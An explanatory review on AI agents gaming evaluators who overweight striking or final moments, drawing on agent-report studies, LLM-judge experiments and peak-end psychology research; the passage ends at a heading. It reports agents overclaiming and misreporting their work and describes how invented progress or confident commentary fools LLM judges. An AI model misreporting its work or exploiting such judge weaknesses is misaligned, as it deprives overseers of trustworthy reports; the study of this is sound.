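# Agents that game evaluators who overweight the most striking or final moments of a task

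## What does it mean to game an evaluator who overweights certain moments?

AI agents now carry out tasks that take hours, such as writing software or reviewing a folder of documents, and the person or program that evaluates the work seldom gives every part equal attention. One impressive result, or the last thing to appear on the screen, can decide the verdict. If developers then train agents on these verdicts, the training may favour agents that do well at those moments and worse everywhere else.

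In an invented but ordinary case, a developer asks a coding agent to add a password-reset feature to a website and leaves it to work alone for two hours. The agent skims the existing code, builds an attractive reset page, does little to handle expired or already used reset links, and runs a couple of tests. It then writes a clear, well-organised final report. What the report says is true, but it describes the page at length and gives the expired links only half a line near the bottom. The developer reads the report, glances at the page and gives the job a high mark.

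Yang, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each action of a coding agent, so its report often becomes their main account of the work. The researchers checked 435 reports from real sessions against the agents' own records, and 37.24% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Much agent-written code reaches a project through a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into the shared code. Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information Needs in Code Review* that the reviewer of a pull request sees the changed lines and the agent's own description of them, but not what the agent read, tried and abandoned. The full logs are often too long to read during a review, and most agent-written pull requests get no review at all. The closing description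 can therefore dominate a verdict because the reviewer has little else to look at.

### Agents, rewards and judges

An agent here means a language model together with the software that lets it read files, run commands, look at the results and choose the next step. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose each step, which in practice is the trained model. Its trajectory is the full step-by-step record of what it saw, did and wrote during one task.

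In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. In a video game, the points can serve as the reward. Nobody has a formula for scoring a password-reset feature, so developers collect judgments instead. They may ask people which of two trajectories is better and train a reward model on the answers. A reward model learns from human or AI judgments to give a score, which then serves as the training signal for a policy. Developers can also use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's output or trajectory.

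An agent can game an evaluator in this way without intending to. If polished endings earned higher scores during training, the policy will tend to produce them, whether or not the model internally represents an evaluator who overweights endings.

### A score with weights

Divide a trajectory into steps numbered 1 to $T$. Let $q_t$ be the quality of step $t$, the mark that a careful observer would give to that step alone. Let $w_t$ be its temporal weight, the share that the step's quality has in the evaluator's overall score. The weights add up to 1, and the judged score is

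$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \, q_t$$

Weighting every step equally gives the plain average. Recency weighting gives later steps more weight than earlier ones of equal importance. Salience weighting gives striking steps more weight than their importance warrants, wherever they occur in the task.

The sum $S$ is a model of evaluators' judgments, though few evaluators actually compute it. Researchers already use models of this kind. Most methods for learning a reward from people's choices between trajectories assume that people add up the steps with equal weight. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a weighted sum of the same form as $S$, giving more weight to steps that resemble an expert's demonstration. On a simulated robot task of closing a box, with 100 human-style preference labels, this method succeeded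 46.8% of the time, against 1.6% for a standard equal-weight method. On an easier lever-pulling task, both succeeded about 98% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of weighting, because the weighted method also had the expert demonstration to draw on. Still, it is a reason not to assume by default that equal weights are correct.

Each step of the password-reset job can be marked out of ten. The patchy run gets 2 for reading the existing code, 9 for the reset page, 3 for handling expired and used links, 3 for testing and 8 for the closing report. A steady run gets 6 for every step.

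| Way of scoring | Patchy run (2, 9, 3, 3, 8) | Steady run (6, 6, 6, 6, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (0.2 each) | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Recency weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6) | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Peak-end score | 8.5 | 6.0 |

With equal weights, the steady run scores one point higher than the patchy run. When the report gets six-tenths of the weight, the patchy run scores 0.1 × (2 + 9 + 3 + 3) + 0.6 × 8 = 6.5 and overtakes the steady run. The peak-end score averages the best step and the last step, which gives the patchy run (9 + 8) / 2 = 8.5. This score is a simple version of the peak-end rule, the tendency to judge an experience by its most intense and last moments.

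The other two scores fix their weights in advance, but the peak-end score's weights depend on the marks, which determine which step counts as the peak. If the agent improved its report to a 10, the report would be both peak and end, and the whole job would score 10. The agent could raise its testing from 3 to 8, or let it fall to 0, without changing the score. Adding five steps of quality 2 before the report would lower the plain average from 5.0 to 3.5 but leave the peak-end score at 8.5. This is an extreme form of duration neglect, the tendency for an experience's length to have little effect on how people judge it afterwards. These differences matter for training because, as *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) emphasises, different ways of combining the same step rewards, such as a sum or a maximum, favour different policies.

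### Shifting effort, borrowing results, changing appearances

An agent whose score depends heavily on one moment can shift effort, which means putting more real work into that moment. The password-reset agent might cut its testing short and spend the time on the report, which would then actually be better. Under the recency weights above, giving up four marks across the early steps to gain one mark on the report raises the score by 0.2, but lowers the plain average by 0.6.

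Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, describe the general version of the problem, in which someone has a fixed amount of effort and the evaluator sees only what it produces. In their classroom example, a student can study, which raises both the homework mark and the test mark, cheat on the test, or look up the homework answers online. The teacher sees only the two marks and must choose how much each will count. Kleinberg and Raghavan object to calling every effort to raise a score "gaming", since studying raises the score too. They quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who lists seven kinds of test preparation, ranging from working harder, through reallocation and coaching, to cheating. Supporters of high-stakes tests hope for only three of the seven. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if an agent can improve the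 visible results by switching from effort the evaluator wants to effort the evaluator doesn't want, no scoring rule based on those results will bring about the wanted effort.

Borrowing moves results from other periods into the moment the evaluator overweights, while the total amount of good work stays the same or falls. An agent could get a feature working early and hold it back for the closing demonstration. It could also borrow from the future by leaving a mess for the next session to clean up. Moving one mark from an early step to the report adds 0.5 to the recency-weighted score but doesn't change the average. One session that Yang and colleagues examined resembles borrowing. An agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was for an older version of the software, and the new version had not yet started.

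It can be hard to tell borrowing from shifted effort by looking at totals. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found that manufacturers' sales are higher at the end of the financial year, and lower at the beginning, than in the middle. Salespeople with annual targets may work harder as the deadline nears, and they may also talk customers into buying in December what they would have bought in January. Both would raise sales at the end of the year, but borrowing in particular would also lower them at the start of the next.

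The easiest response is to change only the appearance of the moment. The evaluator's mark for the last step then rises above its true quality $q_t$, although no step has improved. The temporal weight determines how much this raises the score: a report that looks two marks better than it is adds 1.2 under the recency weights and 0.4 under equal weights. The plainest form is overclaiming, which means reporting work or success that the agent's own record contradicts. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, mention an agent that claimed to have read a file it never opened. Often the agent has also done real work. In another session from Yang and colleagues, the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one that the pull request tracked,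 so the developer had not received the work.

These sessions are examples of borrowed results and empty appearances in agents' reports, but they don't establish that a training score taught the agents to write that way, since an honest mistake about branches would produce the same evidence. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that leave out the harder parts of a large task and then end with long lists of achievements and neat checkmarks. It suspects that the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training, based mostly on one person's heavy use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

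Borrowing and cosmetic changes can harm real work as well as distort the record. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) studied a large government organisation whose staff reported their results strategically to maximise their awards, and found that this harmed the organisation's true goal.

### When weight on the end is right

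Sometimes the final result deserves nearly all the weight. Someone who asks for a working program may not care whether the agent took a roundabout path to it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. In such a task, an agent that shifts its effort towards the finished product is doing what its user wants.

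"The end" of a task, though, can mean either the agent's closing message or the final state of the world. In the guide's example, a flight-booking agent may close by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Only the reservation is worth anything to the traveller. The argument for grading the end therefore supports grading the final state of the world, not the closing message.

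In other tasks, the value is spread across the whole process. In a customer-support conversation, the quality of the exchange is part of what the customer gets, as Anthropic also notes. A security review is worth little if the agent never opened half the files, even if its summary is good. An agent can also do damage along the way that a sound final product does not undo, such as by deleting files or using access keys it had no permission to use.

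A second set of weights makes the distinction exact. Let $v_t$ be the share of the task's true value that depends on step $t$, so that the true value of the run is $V = \sum_t v_t q_t$. If the evaluator marks each single step correctly, the error in the overall score is

$$S - V = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (w_t - v_t)\, q_t$$

This error is zero for a perfectly even run, whatever the weights, which is why the steady run scored 6.0 three times. The error grows when quality is high at moments where the evaluator's weight exceeds the true weight. Gaming an evaluator who overweights certain moments means using that difference in weights to raise $S$ while $V$ stays the same or falls. Changes that affect only appearance add a further error by distorting the marks themselves. Putting extra weight on the end is justified when $w_t$ matches $v_t$, even if both are very uneven.

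The hard part is determining $v_t$, and fitting weights to people's verdicts will not do it. *Preference Transformer* (2023), an earlier method for learning rewards from human choices, infers the importance of each step from those choices, so its weights estimate $w_t$, or how much each step influenced the judge. The expert demonstration in the box-closing experiment at least provides a different kind of evidence, about what the task requires.

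Evaluators can sometimes say what weights they meant to use. *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth* (Lenz, 2014) summarises surveys and more than two dozen experiments on how Americans judge a president's economic record. Voters said they cared about all four years roughly equally, with a little more weight on recent ones, but in practice they judged mainly by the election year. When the experimenters showed people the total growth over the term, the extra weight on the final year disappeared. The weighting was a mistake by the voters' own standard, and it arose because recent figures were easy to find and the total was not. An agent's reviewer could be checked the same way, by showing them the whole trajectory in a form they can take in and seeing whether their verdict changes. A reviewer who has seen everything and still prefers the run with the strong finish may value strong finishes,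 in which case an agent that supplies one is not gaming them.

Finance has long had the same problem, because funds, companies and banks report on dates they know in advance, and outsiders judge a whole period largely by what they can see on those dates. Just before a reporting date, fund managers can change what they hold, which is called window dressing, or buy more of the stocks they already own to raise closing prices, which is called portfolio pumping. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'* reports that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, found that banks also made sizeable adjustments to their positions around the year-end, when regulators collect data on their systemic importance.

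## How far do people judge a whole sequence by its peak and its end?

The peak-end score in the password-reset example is that of an imaginary reviewer who considers only two steps. People looking back on pain can come surprisingly close to this, and psychologists' studies of pain made the pattern famous. It is less certain that people judge someone else's work this way, and the best-known statistics are weaker evidence for it than they look.

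### Cold water, film clips and colonoscopies

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to hold a hand in cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, in water at 14°C. The long trial, with the other hand, began with the same 60 seconds and continued for 30 more as the water warmed by about one degree. Most students found the extra 30 seconds painful, but less so than the first 60. They expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one, although it included all the pain of the short one and added more.

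The students had also turned a dial to show their discomfort from moment to moment, on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 of them, discomfort fell by two points or more during the extra 30 seconds, and 17 of these chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, and only five of them chose it. The peak-end rule predicts this split, because for these 11 the worst and last moments of the long trial were about as bad as those of the short one, which gave them no reason to prefer either. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so the dial did not produce the effect.

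Seventeen of the 32 students correctly said which trial had lasted longer, but the students' judgments of duration barely correlated with their choices (0.16, against 0.80 for their judgments of overall discomfort). One student was heard to mutter that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense." Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people had the information and did not use it. They also call choosing the longer trial a mistake, because they doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to keep the hand in the water.

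Fredrickson and Kahneman tested both pleasant and unpleasant experiences in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (1993). They showed 32 students short clips without a plot, such as penguins diving off a glacier or a medical film of an amputation. Each clip came in two versions, one about half a minute long and the other roughly three times as long. The students moved a slider to show how they felt while watching, then rated the whole clip on a 100-point line. Tripling the length of the pleasant clips raised the average rating only from 49.7 to 52.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the unpleasant clips, rated displeasure rose from 55.2 to 65.3. But the students had felt worse and worse as those clips went on, and once the researchers allowed for the peak and final feelings, length had no effect of its own.

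In a second experiment, 96 other students ranked the same clips at the end of the session. Some knew from the start that they would do this, and the others had to rely on memory. For the unpleasant clips, the correlation between length and ranking was 0.24 among the students who knew and 0.12 among those who didn't. People apparently keep better track of something when they know they will have to judge it.

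Researchers studied colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, as a painful experience with real consequences. Patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds during procedures lasting 4 to 69 minutes. Kahneman and colleagues report that discomfort at the worst and final moments together predicted the patients' later evaluations well, and that duration made no significant difference. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, describes a study that found the same for lithotripsy, a treatment that breaks up kidney stones. That study counted the last three minutes as the end.

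Patients whose procedures end painfully may differ from other patients in many ways, so a randomised trial is more convincing. *Memories of Colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports one with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctors made the final moments less painful by briefly leaving the tip of the instrument in place without moving it. These patients ranked the procedure at 4.1 on average among eight unpleasant experiences, with eight as the worst, against 4.6 for the others. About half of all the patients returned for another colonoscopy in the following years. The odds of returning were 1.41 times as high after the longer procedure, which at that return rate is a difference of eight or nine percentage points. The difference was only just statistically significant by the usual test. A better ending seems to improve how people remember a real procedure, but by much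 less than one might expect from the cold-water choices.

### Peaks, ends and plain averages

These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that people add up their pain moment by moment, because then every extra painful second would make the memory worse. It is harder to rule out that people simply average their pain, because adding a milder stretch can lower the average too.

In an earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman, which Kahneman and colleagues recount, people read a series of discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly given at five-minute intervals, and judged how bad the whole episode had been. They judged the series 2-5-8 to be much worse than 2-5-8-4, even though the longer series has the higher total, 19 against 15. The extra rating lowers the peak-end score from 8 to 6, but it also lowers the plain average from 5 to 4.75, so either rule could explain why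 people judged the shorter series worse. The size of the difference favours the peak-end rule, and across all the series in the experiment a simple combination of peak and end accounted for 94% of the variation in people's judgments.

Which of these two rules evaluators follow matters most for gaming, because an agent can neglect the middle of a job without lowering its rating only if evaluators follow the peak-end rule.

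*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from studies of the peak-end rule. The peak and end together correlated with people's overall evaluations at 0.581 (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661). The peak and end predicted evaluations better than the first moment, the least intense moment or the trend over time did, and duration had essentially no effect. These results support the rule, but the average of the whole experience predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end did.

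This is possible because the peak, the end and the average tend to rise and fall together. A careful worker is usually careful throughout, and a painful procedure is usually painful at most points. Suppose a task has $T$ steps whose quality varies equally, and the quality of any two steps correlates at $\rho$. Suppose also that a perfectly even-handed judge gives every step the same weight. The correlation between this judge's verdicts and the quality of the last step alone is then

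$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (T-1)\rho}{T}}$$

With ten steps and a modest $\rho$ of 0.3, $r$ is 0.61. The judge gave the last step a tenth of the weight, yet a researcher who recorded only the last step and the verdict would find a correlation slightly higher than the one in the meta-analysis. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that the judge ignored the middle.

Fredrickson and Kahneman picked film clips that stayed much the same throughout, which made it easy to vary duration cleanly but made the clips a poor way to compare the peak-end rule with an average. For the unpleasant clips, the peak feeling and the final feeling correlated at 0.91. The final feeling correlated with the overall rating at 0.66, but at only 0.04 when the researchers held the peak constant. For the pleasant clips, that correlation dropped from 0.70 to 0.25, so the ending did seem to contribute something separate.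 The researchers also calculated the average feeling over each clip, but left it out of the main analysis because it added no new information.

Researchers disagree about whether the peak or the end matters more. Armitage cites the meta-analysis for the view that the peak does. Galiani, Hajj and colleagues (2016) review earlier work in *Voter Response to Peak and End Transfers* and write that later studies observed the effect of the end more reliably.

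Experiments that changed only the ending, such as the cold-water study and the randomised colonoscopy trial, are better evidence than any of these correlations. Both found that the ending had an effect, but neither can show how much weight people gave the middle.

### Longer and more varied experiences

Holding a hand in cold water is brief and involves one kind of feeling. In *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) wanted to study an experience closer to ordinary life, so they showed 40 students a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes. The viewer plays an android that two scientists have just brought to consciousness. The scientists are delighted, then one attacks the other, and the film ends as he unplugs the android. Afterwards the students retold the story and rated their feelings, first for the whole film and then for each part of their own retelling,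 which had about 11 parts on average. They repeated the overall ratings about a week later.

The table gives the percentage of the variation in overall ratings that each measure accounted for on its own. "Pleasantness" is how positive or negative the students felt, and "arousal" is how calm or stirred up they were.

| Measure | Pleasantness, same day | Pleasantness, a week later | Arousal, same day | Arousal, a week later |
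|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 41.9 | 24.2 | 21.6 | 43.6 |
| End | not significant | not significant | 24.2 | 34.7 |
| Peak and end averaged | not significant | 29.1 | 26.5 | 44.2 |
| Average of all parts | 29.3 | 46.2 | 47.2 | 44.3 |

The plain average was the best predictor in three of the four comparisons, though only barely in the last. The ending predicted pleasantness poorly. Students rated the final part 3.8 out of 9 on average, but rated the whole film 5.9 on the same day. If they had judged the film mainly by its ending, the overall rating should have been much lower. It was also higher than the 4.9 they gave the average part, so they were not simply averaging either.

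I would not rest much on the exact ranking of the measures, since 40 people is a small sample.

The students rated the separate parts from memory after rating the whole film, so their overall impression may have influenced those ratings. That would make the average of the parts seem to predict the overall rating better than it really does.

*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of longer stretches of life that found limits to the peak-end rule. In one, people in three national samples reconstructed a whole day episode by episode. Their average feeling, weighted by the length of each episode, best predicted how they judged the day. They largely ignored its ending, and the peak mattered mainly when they compared one day with another. In a study of holidays lasting 2 to 16 days, the average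 over 24-hour periods best predicted remembered happiness, both straight afterwards and a month later. People who looked back on meals neglected duration, as the peak-end rule predicts, but the peak and the end had hardly any effect on their judgments.

Li and colleagues describe a study in which peaks and ends predicted evaluations made soon after an experience, but lost their influence between three and seven weeks later, when people relied more on general knowledge of what such events are like. People can also give duration more weight when something draws their attention to it, as a long wait at a clinic might.

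In *Questioning the End Effect* (2016), Tully and Meyvis challenge the second half of the peak-end rule, arguing that people do not inherently give endings too much weight. An ending may still matter for other reasons. The last scene of a film may reveal what the earlier scenes meant, and the last hour of a job may be when the worker finds out whether the product works. A judge who gives such an ending extra weight is responding to what it contains, and might respond just as strongly if the same information came in the middle.

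A two-hour coding job, with its reading, false starts and testing, is more like a working day than a minute in cold water, so a person who watched the whole job might weight its parts fairly evenly. But most reviewers of agents don't watch the whole job. They never had the experiences they would need to average, so we can't use the evidence on memory to predict how they will judge it. Studies of people who evaluate somebody else are closer to their situation.

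### Judging somebody else

The colonoscopy researchers also asked the doctor and the nurse in the room, who could not see the patient's own ratings, how much discomfort each patient had suffered overall. According to Kahneman and colleagues, the doctors' and nurses' judgments followed the worst and the final moments and were unrelated to the length of the procedure. Professional observers can therefore show the same pattern as the people in pain. But there is no agreed formula for total discomfort, so it is hard to prove an observer wrong.

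Judgements about money are easier to check, because everyone agrees that payments add up. Galiani and colleagues summarise several laboratory experiments that use payments. In one, by Langer, Sarin and Weber, business students watched two series of about ten payments each, chose the one they preferred and received its total. They chose well, apparently by keeping a running sum. When participants also had to do a demanding mental task, they chose the series with the higher total less often and leaned towards the one that ended well. Yu, Lagnado and Chater had people play a slot machine for two sessions of 50 payouts each. The players preferred sessions in which the average of the largest and last payouts was higher, even when the total was lower.

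Huber, Hill and Lenz (2012) studied a situation closer to evaluating a worker. Each participant received tokens, later exchangeable for cash, from an "allocator" over as many as 32 rounds. Luck affected each payment, but some allocators paid more than others on average. After 16 rounds the participant could keep the allocator or draw a new one. Each of the 16 payments was equally good evidence of how much the allocator would pay later, so a participant who wanted the most money should have weighted them equally.

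Some participants knew about this choice before the first payment, and the rest learned of it only after round 12. The average over all 16 rounds influenced people's decisions, but those who found out late relied more heavily on rounds 13 to 16. Both groups saw the same kind of payments and had the same reason to judge them well. They differed only in when they learned that they would have to judge them, much like the students who ranked film clips from memory.

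Attention during the work therefore seems to be at least part of the explanation. This fits the experiments Lenz summarised, in which the extra weight voters gave to the final year disappeared when they saw total growth. A developer who leaves an agent alone for two hours and returns for the report has had less chance to keep a running tally than any of these participants.

### Cash payments before an election

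Galiani and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens outside the laboratory. The Honduran government was paying poor families who sent a child to school or attended health check-ups. Researchers randomly divided 816 poor villages into three groups, and each group received the payments at different times before the presidential election of November 2013.

In 150 villages, the payments began in June 2012, and the agency in charge rushed out large catch-up payments shortly before a survey in March 2013. Another 150 villages received almost nothing until June 2013, then received large catch-up payments. In the remaining 516, payments stayed closer to the official schedule. The first two groups therefore had larger peak and final payments than the third.

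Turnout was 61% in the villages on the regular schedule. Compared with those villages, it was 2.5 percentage points higher in the villages with early catch-up payments and 2.3 points higher in the villages that had to wait. The governing party's share of all registered voters rose by 2.4 and 1.9 points respectively, from a base of 27%. The total amount of money can't easily explain this. By election day, the villages that waited had received about as much per registered voter as those on the regular schedule, and the villages with early catch-up payments had received about $76 more than either. Yet the effect on voting was nearly the same in both groups with large catch-up payments.

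Galiani and colleagues estimated the effects of the total and of the peak-end average separately. An extra $5 per registered voter in the peak-end average raised turnout by 0.6 points and the governing party's share by 0.5. The estimated effect of the total was close to zero.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the peak from that of the end, because the two correlated at 0.92. For 44% of the households that received money, the last payment was also the largest or the only one. A third of the villages in the regular group received no payments before the election, so the group is a less clean comparison than the schedule suggests. People may also have voted this way because they reasonably took the largest or latest payment as the best available sign of what the government would do for them in future. Galiani and colleagues say they could not test this directly.

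Either way, if voters respond to a large recent payment rather than to the total, a governing party has little reason to make payments arrive regularly. The party in the study benefited from the delays, but nothing in the study suggests that it planned them. They came from the timing of surveys and from the agency's rush to catch up.

### Who gets the blame when a team fails?

In *The Recency Bias in the Attribution of Credit and Blame*, Baranski and Muñoz-Herrera (2024) studied how people evaluate work done by several people in turn. They filmed students each building the same Lego set alone, then edited the films into videos of three-person teams. The first builder placed 40% of the pieces, the second 20% and the last 40%. Online participants watched one video, learned whether the team had finished in time, and chose which builder to hire. They earned a $2 bonus if that builder had finished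 the whole set in time when working alone.

After a failure, 47% of managers hired the first builder and only 14% hired the last. After a success, 36% hired the first and 40% hired the last, a difference that could be due to chance. Their answers about responsibility followed the same pattern. When the team failed, 67% blamed the last builder and 15% blamed the first.

The managers knew that the researchers had put the teams together afterwards, so the last builder could not have noticed that time was short and sped up. They had not forgotten the earlier work either, since on average they thought the first and last builders had placed almost the same share of the pieces. After a failure, they said the last builder had the hardest part 43% of the time, against 17% for the first, which should have excused the last builder. When Baranski and Muñoz-Herrera adjusted for these perceptions, the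 gap in hiring stayed as large as before.

A second study used 621 new managers and real teams, whose members knew how much time had passed. Managers again hired the last builder less often after a failure. This time they also did so after a success, but that gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for how fast each builder had worked.

The last builder took the blame for failure but got no special credit for success. A fixed extra weight on the last step would not produce this pattern, because a good ending should then help the last builder about as much as a bad ending hurts. If reviewers of agents behave similarly, an agent would gain more by avoiding a visible failure at the end than by ending impressively. This is a guess from a different setting, because the managers were choosing between people, while a developer who marks one agent's trajectory has nobody else to blame.

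Hart and Matthews (2023) argue in *Quality Control* that earlier voting experiments cut short the process in which people gather information about performance and form a judgment as they go. In eleven experiments that allowed the full process, they found a clear recency bias but little support for the idea that voters judge blindly. Participants formed judgments quickly, made reasonable use of cues, and regularly compared a government's performance with a benchmark, even when the information was complicated and changeable.

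Consistent with this, participants in the allocator experiment used the whole record to some extent, but gave its last part too much weight when they had not been ready to judge. The evidence on performance suggests that people give moderately more weight to recent events, and that this tendency grows when they are distracted or unprepared. It gives much less support to the idea that reviewers consider only the peak and the end.

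### Rating a conversation

Conversations add a complication, because people can disagree about whether one has ended. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier experiment by Fredrickson in which people talked with a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions. Some believed they were meeting for the last time, and others expected to continue on another day. People's feelings during the final session closely matched their view of the whole relationship if they thought it was over, but not at all if they expected to meet again. The final session was equally recent for everyone, so recency alone cannot explain why it had special weight for people who took it to be an ending.

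An agent's closing report marks the end of a task in the same way. A reviewer who reads "all tasks complete" may treat that message differently from an identical summary halfway through the job, though the participants in Fredrickson's experiment were not judging work.

Li and colleagues surveyed 324 patients at a hospital in Xinjiang, China, typically about four minutes after a consultation. Patients' trust in the doctor had a correlation of 0.861 with their ratings of the end of the visit, the highest correlation in the survey. The correlation was 0.839 for ratings of the main part of the visit and 0.830 for ratings of its high points. Each patient answered all the questions in one sitting, and Li and colleagues warn that a general good impression can carry over from one answer to the next. Because the correlations are so close, the survey is weak evidence that the ending mattered more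 than the rest.

Chatbot users can rate each reply (turn-level satisfaction) or the whole conversation (session-level satisfaction). The last reply's rating would correlate strongly with the overall rating even if users weighted every turn equally. The last turn may also deserve extra weight, since people often stop when they have what they came for or have given up. To measure any overweighting of the last reply, a researcher could show raters the same conversation with different last replies, then compare the change in the overall rating with the change from altering an equally important reply in the middle.

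## Do automated judges and reward models overweight the same moments?

An LLM judge is easier to study than a human reviewer, because it can grade the same trajectory many times with one detail changed and no memory of the earlier versions. Researchers have used this method to test whether judges overweight what the agent asserts or presents vividly, and whether they overweight what comes last. An agent's closing report is both an assertion and an ending, so a judge that accepts a false one could have either bias. There is good evidence that judges trust assertions too much, but the evidence that they favour endings is thin and mixed.

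### Changing only the agent's commentary

Many agents write a short passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before each action, and judges often see it alongside the actions and screenshots. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how much this reasoning affects the verdict. The researchers had a language model rewrite the reasoning at every step of 800 agent trajectories, which covered 659 web tasks such as booking and shopping. The actions and screenshots stayed the same, so the correct verdict could not change.

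Nine models that can read text and images, all from 2024 and 2025, then judged whether each run had succeeded. The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of failed runs that a judge marks as successes.

In one task, the agent had to find a hot-spring package in Beppu, Japan, starting on 30 March, but it selected 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the run as a failure because the date was wrong. In the rewritten version, the agent's reasoning included the claim that it had selected 30 March and that the system had confirmed this. Gemini marked this version as a success, although the record still showed the click on 31 March.

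Some rewrites changed only the style. Making the agent sound more confident raised the false positive rate by 5 to 10 points, and making it sound slow and careful had a smaller effect. Other rewrites changed the content by inventing progress, blaming imaginary faults in the website, or quietly redefining the task to fit what the agent had done. Inventing progress had the largest effect, raising the share of failed runs that GPT-4o wrongly passed from 29% with the original reasoning to about 56%. Blaming the website raised o4-mini's rate from about 6% to 14%.

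A judge's performance on the original runs poorly predicted how easily false reasoning would mislead it. GPT-4o and o4-mini had nearly the same F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at 0.85 and 0.87, but invented progress raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 27 points and o4-mini's by only 7.5.

Poor vision can explain only part of why the judges relied on the commentary. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written descriptions, invented progress still raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 17.5 points.

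The researchers also ran two live agents, both using the same model, on 50 web tasks. One was instructed to report problems plainly, and the other to sound confident and treat problems as minor. Their true success rates were almost identical, but the judge GLM-4.1V overestimated the confident agent's rate by 19.6 points, and the judge GPT-4o overestimated it by 22.9. Fifty tasks is a small sample, and the instructions could also have changed what the agents did, which is why the main experiment kept the actions fixed. Because the confident agent was instructed to sound that way, the result does not show how often agents describe their work like this unprompted.

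None of this shows that judges favour endings, because the rewriting affected every step. Suppose it makes each step look $b$ marks better than it was. The weights add up to 1, so the judged score becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,(q_t + b) = S + b$$

The score rises by $b$ whatever the weights are, so a judge that weighted all steps equally would be misled as much as one that counted only the last step.

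### Warnings, rubrics and more computation

The simplest remedy is to warn the judge. The researchers told it to base its decision on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly. The table shows how much invented progress raised the judge's false positive rate with and without this warning.

| Judge | Rise without warning (points) | Rise with warning (points) |
|---|---|---|
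| o4-mini | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 | 32 |

The warning helped least where the judge was most easily misled. The researchers also tried a rubric, in which the judge listed the key points of the task and then checked each one. This helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning did. With either remedy, several judges still had rises of ten points or more.

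Extra computation helped somewhat. Invented progress raised Claude Sonnet 4's false positive rate by about 36% when the model could reason for up to 1,000 tokens (word fragments), and by 22% when it could use up to 8,000. For GPT-4o, the increase fell from nearly 93% with a majority vote over 4 verdicts to 84% with 32. These percentages appear to be relative to each judge's original false positive rate.

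These remedies also made judges reject more good work. When judges were given a strong warning, or the agent's reasoning was removed, the share of successful runs they recognised fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. Honest commentary helps a judge understand what a series of clicks was for, so hiding it removes useful evidence. The researchers concluded that the remedies mostly made judges stricter, without making them much better at telling real progress from invented progress.

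### Judges that can check for themselves

A judge with tools should have less need to trust anyone's account, because it can run the code or query the database itself. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave such tools to four judges: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open-weight models. Each judge graded every run three times, and the majority decided the verdict. It then graded the run three more times after being told falsely in its instructions that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

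The note caused judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one case, the agent had moved a database of 200 rows. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, with and without the note, but failed the run when the note was included.

In 75% of the Opus judge's harmful reversals and 67% of the Sonnet judge's, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. These two judges' reversals were somewhat more common in runs where they had taken more turns. That is only a correlation, and difficult cases may both take longer and be easier to overturn. For the other two judges, reversals were less common in longer investigations.

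In a separate test with Sonnet 4.6, telling the judge in a note that the run contained a certain kind of error had much more effect than asking it to check for one. Using "definitely" had more effect than using "might", and attributing the note to a domain expert had more effect than attributing it to an earlier LLM judge.

An agent that wants to look successful has less of an advantage than this imaginary expert, whose note came from outside and carried an authority that an agent's own report lacks. On four of the five sets of tasks, the judges were also easier to talk into failing good work than into passing bad work. So Brown and colleagues' 40% doesn't estimate how often an agent's false report would succeed, but it does show that a judge may collect decisive evidence and still not use it.

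### Do vivid answers score higher?

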